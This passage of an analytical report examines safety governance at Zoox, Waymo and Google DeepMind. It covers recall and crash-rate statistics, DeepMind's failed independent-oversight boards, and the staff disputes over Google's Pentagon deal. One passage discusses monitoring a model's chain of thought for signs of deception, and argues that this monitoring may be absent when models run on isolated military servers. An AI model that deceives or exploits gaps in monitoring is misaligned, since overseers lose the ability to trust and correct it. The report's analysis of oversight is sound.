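Waymo was developed inside Google and never acquired, which makes it a useful but limited comparison for Zoox. Both have a very rich owner, so if they behave alike, the reason could be that acquisition makes no difference or that large technology companies treat their self-driving units in similar ways.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports more than a dozen incidents. Waymo stopped using freeways but kept operating normally on other streets, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC11, 2026). Zoox similarly decided in April 2025 to resume only where speed limits were low. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*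 (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November the number of recalled cars was 4,488 and Waymo still had no final fix. Zoox's slowest repair took 197 days, so neither company consistently fixes problems quickly.

Recalls per mile is a misleading way to compare Zoox with Waymo. Waymo has driven well over 100 million miles without a person at the wheel, while Zoox has driven a few million at most, so Zoox would look much worse. A software fault leads to one recall of the whole fleet, whether it has 100 cars or 4,000. The larger company will therefore nearly always have fewer recalls per mile, even if its software is no better.

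Crashes per mile would be a fairer measure if both companies counted the same kinds of crash on similar roads. Zoox has to give NHTSA the monthly mileage of each car in its demonstration programme, but none of the unredacted conditions requires Zoox to publish it. Evans's total covers only driverless miles in the robotaxi. The two motorcycle crashes involved test cars with safety drivers, so her total can't be used to calculate a crash rate that includes them.

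### What two million miles can prove

Evans said in the first half of 2026 that Zoox had just passed two million driverless miles. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in two million miles is

2,000,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 0.024.

If fatal crashes happen independently of each other, an average human driver would have a 97.6% chance (e^(−0.024)) of causing no deaths over two million miles, and so would almost certainly have matched Zoox's record. A driver ten times as deadly would very probably have matched it too, with a 79% chance of causing no deaths. With 95% confidence, this record rules out only death rates above 150 per 100 million miles, which is 125 times the national average.

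To show with 95% confidence that its fleet is safer than average, an operator needs 250 million miles without a death. At the average rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, an average driver would be expected to cause three deaths over that distance and would have only about a 5% chance, or e^(−3), of causing none. If the fleet caused one death, the requirement would rise to about 395 million miles.

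These totals change slightly with the inputs. If the national rate has fallen to 1.1, the expected number of deaths becomes 0.022 and the required distance becomes 273 million miles. If Zoox has doubled its mileage since the interview, the expected number is still below 0.05. The choice of comparison matters more, because the national rate includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, whereas NHTSA's 2025 letter limited Zoox to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. If the human death rate on such roads were half the national rate, Zoox would need to drive 500 million miles.

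If each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 105 would need nearly 50 years to reach 250 million miles, while a fleet of 2,500 would need two. Zoox must therefore put thousands of cars on the road before it can collect the evidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers. Until then, regulators have to rely on more common events such as injuries, hard braking and lane crossings, and on whether Zoox tests its software properly.

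### Testing discipline and Amazon's influence

The recall reports contain some evidence about testing. In April 2025, Zoox took four days to get from a first software fix to a verified one. In May, it tested the fix in simulation and on real cars for up to a week, then spent up to five more days on the safety clearance process. Its driverless fleet was idle throughout. Zoox evidently has checks that software must pass before release, and it used them even though they delayed the fleet's return to the road.

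Zoox has not disclosed in these reports what an update must achieve to pass the gate, or whether one has ever failed, so it is unclear how strict the gate is. A Safety Committee at Zoox decided to file each of the last four recalls, but the reports don't identify its members or show whether it can stop a launch. In April 2025 the committee first met on the day full service resumed, and its recorded role was to decide on the recall, so someone else may have approved the return to the road. Zoox also sought confidential treatment for parts of its application for a commercial exemption, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). In the exemption file, NHTSA blacked out the description of the measurements Zoox had to supply before it could run more than 50 cars.

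Amazon doesn't appear in any of those four recall reports. It would be absent whether it left safety decisions to Zoox or gave instructions privately, because the form covers only the manufacturer, the defect and the remedy. The report wouldn't show, for example, whether Amazon urged Zoox to ground its cars in May 2025 or complained about the delay. Evidence of Amazon's influence would be in Zoox's budgets, its managers' bonus terms and the minutes of its Safety Committee, which recall reports don't have to include.

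## Negotiators' accounts: DeepMind's attempt to keep independent oversight under Google

Neither Zoox nor Amazon has described how they settle disagreements, but DeepMind's founders have been more open about their dealings with Google. They wanted outsiders to have real power over what Google did with their work, and negotiated for it for seven years after selling the company. The negotiations failed, but the people who took part have described what they asked for.

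Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. The fullest account of what followed is *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis for which Mallaby had long access to him.

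### What Google agreed to in 2014

The founders bargained from a strong position. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Facebook had also offered more money than Google. Hassabis later said he chose Google partly because it readily accepted his ethical conditions. Google agreed to a safety board and promised not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance.

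Neither company has published the wording, and descriptions of the promise differ. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes a broader version from Hassabis: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". When Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he had signed a contract ruling out military use, Hassabis didn't dispute it. The difference matters because selling lorry-scheduling software to an army would break a ban on military purposes but not a ban on weapons.

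Hodson reported that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drew it up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A source close to both companies said all three founders sat on the board, but the companies did not publish a list of members.

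On this description, the board's main power applied to AGI, which did not exist. Google could use what DeepMind made, from its Go-playing program to its medical software, without asking the board. Somebody would also have had to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Google had good commercial reasons to say that none did yet. In July 2026, twelve years after the sale, Hassabis still thought AGI was a few years away, so this power would not yet have come into effect.

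The agreement would also have been hard to enforce. It was a contract between DeepMind and Google, which now owned DeepMind. A company's directors normally decide whether it sues, and under English law a majority shareholder can vote them out, so DeepMind was unlikely ever to sue Google. The founders might have had standing if they had signed in their own names, but employees and the public almost certainly had none. Hodson's source believed the agreement gave DeepMind "solid legal backing", but none of the founders has publicly tried to use it.

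### The board that met once

Months after the sale, Hassabis was still setting up the board, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. A safety board did not meet until August 2015, when Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted it at his rocket company, SpaceX. Google's leaders, DeepMind's founders and a few outsiders attended. The board never met again. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, whose timeline appears in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a critical commentary from July 2026, describes "one informal meeting" and says that the companies then effectively abandoned the board.

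By the end of 2015, Musk had helped to found OpenAI, which became one of DeepMind's main rivals. This exposed a serious problem with the safety board's design. Such a board needs members who understand the technology, but the outsiders who cared most about AGI in 2015 were also the most likely to start or fund a competitor, so DeepMind could not reasonably show them its unpublished research.

But a conflict of interest among some members is a reason to replace those members. Google and DeepMind could have appointed academics or retired engineers and barred them from working for rivals, but they let the board lapse. From economic theory, one might have expected oversight based on a promise to end the first time it required the parent to give up something important. This board ended before it had required Google to give up anything, and there is no sign that it ever made a decision.

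### Nine seats

After Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, DeepMind's founders sought a more formal arrangement in which DeepMind would have a board of nine. According to Mallaby, three members would come from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside.

If such a board decided by simple majority, a motion would need five of the nine votes. When DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, each would need two of the three outsiders to win, so the outsiders would decide the dispute. That would give them much more power than an advisory panel has, though it would depend on how they were chosen. If Alphabet could choose all three, it would in practice control six votes.

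The founders also had to deal with Alphabet's rights as owner. Under both English and Delaware law, a sole shareholder can rewrite the company's constitution, including any rule the company has made harder to change. A nine-seat board could have lasted only if Alphabet had given up some of its shares or bound itself in a separate contract that another party could enforce.

Alphabet never set up this board, probably because of money. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and Alphabet covered the loss. Under the nine-seat plan, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind, but three board members it did not employ could have sided with DeepMind against it on how to use the results.

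### A plan to leave

According to Mallaby, the founders also prepared to leave Google altogether and gathered $5 billion in pledges from outside backers. He told Axios that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal (*How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

The $5 billion in pledges would have covered more than eleven years of DeepMind's costs at their 2017 level. Those costs were about £336 million, or roughly $430 million at the time, counting both its loss and the £54 million it billed other Alphabet companies. In practice the money would have run out much sooner, because the cost of AI research was rising quickly and DeepMind would have had to buy its computing power from somebody else. Some of the pledges might also never have been paid.

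The larger obstacle was that Google owned the company. Hodson reports that the sale terms prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, but that restriction alone did not entitle the founders to take it with them. Without Google's consent, they could leave only by resigning and hoping their staff would follow.

Many employees probably would have left with Hassabis. Hodson says they felt closer to him and his mission than to Google, and argues that their loyalty gave him considerable power over Google, DeepMind's only shareholder. Google would rather have had these researchers in a more independent DeepMind than at Facebook. But it could also pay people to stay. The founders and early employees were still waiting for part of the sale money, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' payouts by two years. Hassabis's shares were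 worth perhaps £100 million.

The founders didn't leave. The plan may have been most useful as a threat, since Google had a reason to offer something better as long as it believed they might leave.

### The "global interest company"

The most ambitious design would have turned DeepMind into what its founders called a "global interest company". Google would have provided $15 billion over ten years, according to Mallaby, but DeepMind would have been separate from it. English law has no company type with this name. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the options DeepMind's leaders put forward included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The founders argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

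Under the other plans, an owner with all the votes could replace the directors. This plan addressed that weakness because companies with a non-profit structure commonly have no shareholders, so nobody can buy all the votes. It would also have freed the directors from having to run DeepMind in the interests of a parent company.

Google would still have had influence as the main funder, providing $1.5 billion a year, about three and a half times what DeepMind spent in 2017. An organisation that grows to fit such a budget can't easily offend the company that supplies it. The plan would have protected DeepMind only if Google had bound itself to keep paying even when it disliked a decision.

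Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh reports that DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives. Such a board might catch real problems, but it doesn't provide outside oversight.

Google had several reasons to refuse. It had paid DeepMind's losses for seven years and wanted products in return. A spin-out would have weakened its control over the research just as the results were becoming valuable. A few months earlier, DeepMind's AlphaFold system had made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. If Google's managers expected AI to become central to its business, they would also have been giving up some control over technology the company would depend on.

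DeepMind had also lost two important allies. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book posted on the forum LessWrong, describes Suleyman as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. By early 2020, he had left DeepMind for a job at Google. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who sympathised with Hassabis's aims and was the closest thing he had to a boss, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019. The founders had negotiated for years with a company whose leaders could change before anyone signed an agreement.

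### How well the accounts agree

Mallaby's book depends heavily on participants' memories, especially those of Hassabis, who still worked for Google when it came out. Hassabis has an obvious interest in a story in which he fought hard for safety and then found a wiser approach. The LessWrong reviewer nevertheless found most of the book carefully researched. Mallaby has also publicly repeated criticism of Hassabis, telling Axios that the "classic criticism" is that he is so consumed with winning the AI race that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

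Singh's summary from May 2021 confirms the long talks, the non-profit structure and the date the talks ended. Hodson's article is harder to reconcile with the negotiators' accounts. He spoke to 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Hodson describes the Ethics Board in the present tense as a strong legal protection. He doesn't mention that a safety board had met only once, more than three years earlier, or that DeepMind's founders had been trying to get away from Google.

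Some of Hodson's sources may not have known, and others may have preferred the reassuring version because DeepMind recruited people who cared about its mission. The contract could also have existed alongside an inactive board that was waiting for an AGI nobody had built. The later account is more believable on whether the board did anything, since Hassabis gains little by admitting that his own safeguard failed.

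The dollar figures are less certain. Hodson mentions neither the $5 billion nor the $15 billion, and people tend to remember private pledges and unsigned offers as round numbers. The figures probably still show the scale of the plans. The accounts are weakest on Google's motives, because a biography of Hassabis gives his reasons more fully than those of the managers who turned him down.

### The panel that watched DeepMind Health

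DeepMind did set up one outside body that worked for a while. In February 2016 the company started a health division under Suleyman. The division's main product, Streams, was an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. By the end of 2017 Suleyman had signed agreements with four large National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Britain. Streams needed confidential medical records, and patients had reason to worry about a Google-owned company having them.

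Suleyman therefore created an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. The panel could question DeepMind's staff, commission its own checks and publish what it found, but it could not stop a contract or a product.

The panel's annual reports criticised DeepMind for doing too little to involve patients and the public, and for leaving its relationship with Google unclear. In its 2018 report, the panel warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much market power, and asked how the unit would resist instructions from Alphabet that conflicted with its promises.

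One member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he feared the panel was more window-dressing than genuine oversight, several people told Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board and can vote on its decisions but don't work for the company. These sources said Suleyman scoffed at the request. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this.

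Huppert disagreed with Bracken, who wanted the power to change decisions. Huppert argued that the panel delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. A non-executive director who loses a vote usually has to keep quiet about it, but a panel member could tell the newspapers. Exposing a decision works only if the company cares about its reputation and panel members learn of the decision before it is final.

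Mallaby's account also includes a complaint from the other side, that outside reviewers had distorted incentives. The complaint has some merit. Reviewers who approve everything look like stooges, so they have a reason to find faults to show their independence. They also don't suffer the consequences if their objections delay an app that could help a sick patient. A panel that wants attention may therefore exaggerate small problems.

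But the company's incentives were distorted too, in the opposite direction. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data, which neither the hospital nor DeepMind had prevented. The complaint would be more convincing if the panel's main warnings had been trivial or wrong, but its warning about Alphabet came true within months.

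On 8 November 2018 Google announced a new division, Google Health, and five days later it emerged that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind maintained that the move did not break this promise, because Google still could not use the data for its other products.

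The panel closed as a result. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British health unit, and the panel would not suit a product Google meant to offer worldwide. This was a reason to redesign the panel, perhaps with members from other countries, but not to end outside review, since a larger business with more patients' records would seem to need more of it.

The hospitals had a stronger position than the panel. DeepMind told Hodson that their contracts would move to Google only if they agreed, so a hospital could refuse and keep its existing terms, at least until the contract ran out. The panel's members could only publish their objections to a decision Google had already made.

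### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis drew a different lesson from these years. Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures." He told Mallaby that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning that the safeguards would work even if DeepMind and Google did not trust each other. He came to think that the effort was better spent building trust with Google's leaders, so that he could help decide safety questions when they arose.

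There is a good argument that an executive whom the parent company trusts can do more for safety than an independent board. Most safety decisions are small and come up quickly, such as whether to delay a model by two weeks or give a team more computers. A board that meets every few months will miss nearly all of them, and its members will know only what the company tells them. A trusted executive hears about plans early, when they are still easy to change. Years of hard bargaining can damage that trust, because each demand for a veto implies that the parent will behave badly.

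Hassabis's influence is also very hard to check. The public would probably never learn whether he had talked Google out of a dangerous launch or kept quiet about one. His influence also protects only what he currently believes in. This matters for the 2014 promise because Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work from its published AI principles in February 2025, and Turner points out that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that the underlying principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

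That may be a reasonable principle, but it replaces a ban with a judgement. An outsider can show that Google has broken a ban on military use by finding one military customer, but when the rule is to weigh benefits against harms, the company does the weighing and can defend almost any contract. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're the same people who we were yesterday," which reassures only those who already trusted them.

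Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract, thinks relying on the influence of safety-minded executives has failed. He argues that if their influence couldn't secure a single binding limit in that contract, it is unlikely to do so elsewhere. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved" and eventually legislation. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

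*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* argues that if Google's chief executive overruled Hassabis, then Hassabis's strategy of steering Google from inside was failing. If he instead changed his mind, as his answers to Perrigo suggest, his influence may be as strong as he believes, but it didn't preserve the promise he had obtained in 2014.

DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to obtain a strong oversight structure after a sale. In 2013 the founders could have refused to sell, and Google had to compete with Facebook for the company. After the sale they could only threaten to leave, and that threat weakened as their research came to depend more on Google's money and computers. The history doesn't show that formal structures are useless, because DeepMind never had a working one with legal force. The safety board met once, the nine-seat board and the global interest company remained proposals,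 and the health panel could only publish its findings.

Hassabis still sees a use for outside rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he called for an American standards body to test the most capable AI models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts, and the body would develop its own tests that the companies had not seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development.

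This is close to the "trustless" safety that he gave up seeking from Google. The two positions are compatible if he objects to a company binding itself while its rivals remain free, since an industry-wide rule would not put Google at a disadvantage. But his proposal weakens the claim that governance structures aren't what makes AI safe. His proposed body also shares a weakness with the $15 billion plan, because most of its money would come from the companies it was meant to check.

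Influence that depends on one person can also change when that person changes jobs. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In his new role he may have more say over Alphabet, or less over which models Google releases. Whoever now runs DeepMind did not start with the trust that Hassabis had built with Google's leaders.

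## Staff accounts: safety work inside Google DeepMind since 2023

Hassabis gave up on formal safeguards because he thought he could do more as a colleague whom Google's leaders trusted. Outsiders can't observe that influence, but DeepMind's employees can see some of its results, such as which contracts Google signs and what happens when staff object. Some have spoken publicly since 2024. Most were unhappy, and none sat in the meetings where Google's leaders made the decisions.

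### Who the safety staff reported to

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Google announced that the unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and Hassabis told his staff much the same in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. The merger placed DeepMind's safety researchers in the organisation that built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products, and so brought them closer to both the models and the launch deadlines.

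A year later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. In a memo, *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety department. Pichai also promised more testing by people who deliberately attack the models, and warned employees that work was no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

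Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years, would run the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. No one took over the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini, the research on frontier models and the Gemini app, so the unit's safety researchers ultimately answer to the person responsible for releasing the product. That was largely true under Hassabis too, but he had spent years bargaining for safeguards. He now advises on the models without running the teams that build them.

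*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said DeepMind was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

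Another complaint in the same article matters more for safety. One engineer said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the area where the Gemini teams worked. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited California. Hassabis's case for trust depended on his hearing about plans early. If he was distant from the people building Gemini, he may have had less influence on their daily decisions than his argument required. One engineer's impression isn't enough to establish that, and a chief executive can influence a launch without visiting the team in person.

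### The team that moved to global affairs

Later that August, news came out that Google was moving about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September. The division's president is Kent Walker, who oversees Google's dealings with governments, according to Google's *Kent Walker* page.

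The Wall Street Journal first reported the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises its report. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members feared they would lose sight of what Gemini's developers were doing and no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

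Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This is hard to reconcile with Pichai's reasoning in 2024, when he wanted such staff close to the people building the models. Both arrangements have advantages, but Google didn't explain why being close to developers had become less important, and the models had become more capable since then.

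The move could in principle make the testers more independent, because they no longer answer to the executive in charge of Gemini. After the Tempe crash, Uber's ATG took its safety staff out of the engineering department so that they wouldn't answer to the people whose work they checked. But ATG created a dedicated safety department, whereas Google moved its testers to a department that represents the company to governments.

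Suppose a tester finds, a week before a launch, that a new model gives useful advice on making a toxin. Her new manager has no launch date to protect, but he may be telling legislators that same week that Google's models need no further regulation, and a written report would be awkward for him. It was also easier for her to learn about a model in time to test it when she worked in the same unit as its developers.

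Neither account of the transfer shows whether the team could ever block a release. If it could, and lost that power in September, Google weakened a check on releases. If it only gave advice, the main loss would be access, and Google could restore much of that by guaranteeing the testers early copies of each model. The refused transfers don't help show which is true, since managers might have refused them either to keep a useful team together or to keep critics away from the research.

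### The safety work that continued

Google DeepMind has published more about catastrophic risks since the merger than before it. In April 2025 it released a long technical plan for making AGI safe. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that it was reasonable to plan mainly for gradual progress but thought the company also needed to prepare for a sudden jump in capability. He described the plan for that case as little more than pressing an alarm button. He wanted the company to decide in advance who could press it and what would happen next, because there would be great pressure not to. His objection was about the authority to stop work, which more technical research wouldn't provide.

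The company's main written safety policy is its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024. It lists capabilities that could make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, and describes the tests and safeguards that apply as a model approaches them. Google revised it in February and September 2025, and it had reached version 3.1 by July 2026. The company also publishes test results, though not always promptly. Its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in April 2025, about three weeks after the model became publicly available. It published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's tests under the framework in November 2025, the month it released the model.

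These documents are good evidence that safety research continued and grew after the merger. They are weaker evidence about launches, because the company writes the framework, runs the tests and can revise both. The reports that follow the September 2026 transfer will be more informative. Tests for biological and chemical risks are central to the framework, and the people who moved to global affairs were doing that kind of work. If the reports arrive later or cover less, the staff's fears were probably justified.

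The February 2025 revision came out on the same day that Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work. Google was adding rules about what its models might do by accident or when criminals use them, while removing rules about what its own customers might do with them. Restricting customers loses Google contracts, whereas guarding against accidents and criminal use mostly takes researchers' time and makes the product better.

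### From a ban to "any lawful government purpose"

Google adopted its public ban in 2018 because employees forced it to. About 4,000 signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google abandoned the project and adopted AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. Because of those principles, it dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

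That episode counts against the prediction that a voluntary promise will fail the first time the parent company would have to give up something important to keep it. In 2018, Google gave up the contract when it could have rewritten its principles. The economic argument left out the employees, who were then hard to replace and willing to act together.

They had less success later. In a letter that TIME reported in 2024, DeepMind staff objected to military contracts and wrote that they believed their leaders shared their concerns. Google answered that it complied with its AI principles, but within a year it had removed the relevant bans from them.

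In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military to stop using its products. In April, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

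Under Google's agreement with the Pentagon, as quoted by Turner, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words", Nolan reported.

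The wording supports him. A ban works if the supplier can refuse to serve a customer who breaks it, but this clause doesn't let Google refuse any use that the government considers lawful. Google would also struggle to learn of a breach, because the work is classified.

Managers reassured staff that Google was only providing access to its commercial models, on terms that were standard in the industry. Turner thinks this misleads people who imagine the military sending questions to Google's computers, where Google could check them. He guesses that Google installs its models on isolated military servers. The Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deception. If Turner is right about the servers, Google's trained staff couldn't do this monitoring there, and he doubts that anyone else would do it by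 default. Google's most sensitive customer may therefore be using its models without a safeguard that works in Google's own data centres.

Google's internal ethics review has stopped at least one military project. In February 2026, after the review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner quotes. The reviewers knew what that product was for, but a contract for any lawful purpose gives them no particular use to examine. The April agreement therefore probably weakened the review, even if nobody changed its rules.

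### Turner's campaign

Turner worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years. He first tried to influence Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that violated the pledge. Dean voluntarily and publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

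Turner then took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to build profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance with the first rule. Seven senior employees, two of them from Google's cloud business, would have reviewed contracts and could have delayed each by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled them, but each override would have appeared in an annual report to the company's AI staff.

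Turner's proposal was far more modest than the board with three outside members that DeepMind's founders had once sought. The reviewers would all have been Google employees with only advisory power. But Google couldn't have quietly ignored them or shut them down, because closing the body would have required advance notice and a list of its unresolved findings.

Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him to expect no answer for months. Google signed the agreement before the end of April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and says that Google never announced it internally.

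More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Nolan, who counts over 580 signers, dates the letter after the deal, but Turner says he had heard about it by the weekend before the deal became public. At least 18 of the signers held senior posts, according to Quartz (2026), and the signers also asked for a permanent ethics board that included employees. IBTimes UK reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, told Bloomberg the company had responded to such concerns by encouraging staff to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad."

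Turner's account is strong evidence of what he did and what responses he received. He gives dates, and the New York Times reported on the petition independently. He was unemployed when he published and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so he had no new employer to please. He also includes facts that don't suit his argument, such as the drone contest. Other parts of the account depend on his word alone, including his claim that senior managers kept assuring him Google would not sign. He won't quote private conversations, and he tells readers to weigh his descriptions of them accordingly.

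Turner is less convincing when he infers what happened in discussions he wasn't part of. He concludes that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least one binding term. But Dean may have threatened and failed, or argued hard without threatening. Dean left Google on 5 August to start a company, and Turner added a note to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had honoured his pledge. That seems too generous. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, and Alphabet is a founding investor in the new business.

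Turner also bases his low opinion of Hassabis's influence on the outcome. Even if Hassabis did soften the contract, Turner thinks Google's terms were close to the worst he could imagine, and weaker than OpenAI's. Turner says Kirsch independently reached the same conclusion about Hassabis's influence in an essay called *Trust is not Governance*. Kirsch's agreement carries some weight because he still worked at DeepMind at the time and had more to lose by saying so.

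### The union and the secrecy agreements

Few staff resigned over the deal. Turner knew of only one other person who had, an Android security director named René Mayrhofer, although Axios reported in August that multiple employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving. In May 2026 DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt of its kind at a leading AI lab. They wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of the vote among the union's members at DeepMind supported the bid.

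That figure overstates support in the lab, because union members are more likely than their colleagues to want a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides also disagreed about which staff the union should represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

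A recognised union could give safety staff some protection they now lack, because managers would find it harder to punish them for objecting. It wouldn't automatically give them a say over which customers Google serves or what it launches. Employers negotiate with unions mainly over pay and conditions, so Google could recognise this one and still refuse to discuss the Pentagon.

In November 2026, DeepMind employees complained about agreements that bar them from criticising the company. Many had signed one as a condition of their job. Drawing on the Washington Post's reporting, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion and some compared the rule to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee thought the purpose was "to basically intimidate people", whether or not a court would enforce the agreement.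 British law overrides such clauses where they would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but employees have to be confident that their disclosure qualifies. Wilkins includes no response from Google.

DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses, which can temporarily stop departing staff from joining a rival. Google told Business Insider that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used these clauses selectively, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California, where Google has its headquarters, doesn't enforce them. In London, they give employees more to lose by resigning, which weakens the threat to quit that gave employees their influence in 2018.

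These confidentiality agreements keep details out of the public record, which also leans towards complaint because contented employees rarely contact reporters. Nolan's article relies on three current employees and one former one, and the letter's 600 signers were a small fraction of Google's workforce. The accounts contain a good deal about morale, reporting lines and contracts that had already leaked, but no case in which managers released a model after it failed a safety test. Such a case may never have happened, but the people who knew about one would have had the most to fear from describing it.

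### OpenAI and the effect of ownership

OpenAI has made similar changes, which suggests that Google's ownership did not cause the ones at DeepMind. OpenAI has large investors, but no company has ever bought it. In May 2024 it dissolved a safety team set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2026 it merged its safety work into its research organisation. Reports also said that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, though OpenAI disputes this.

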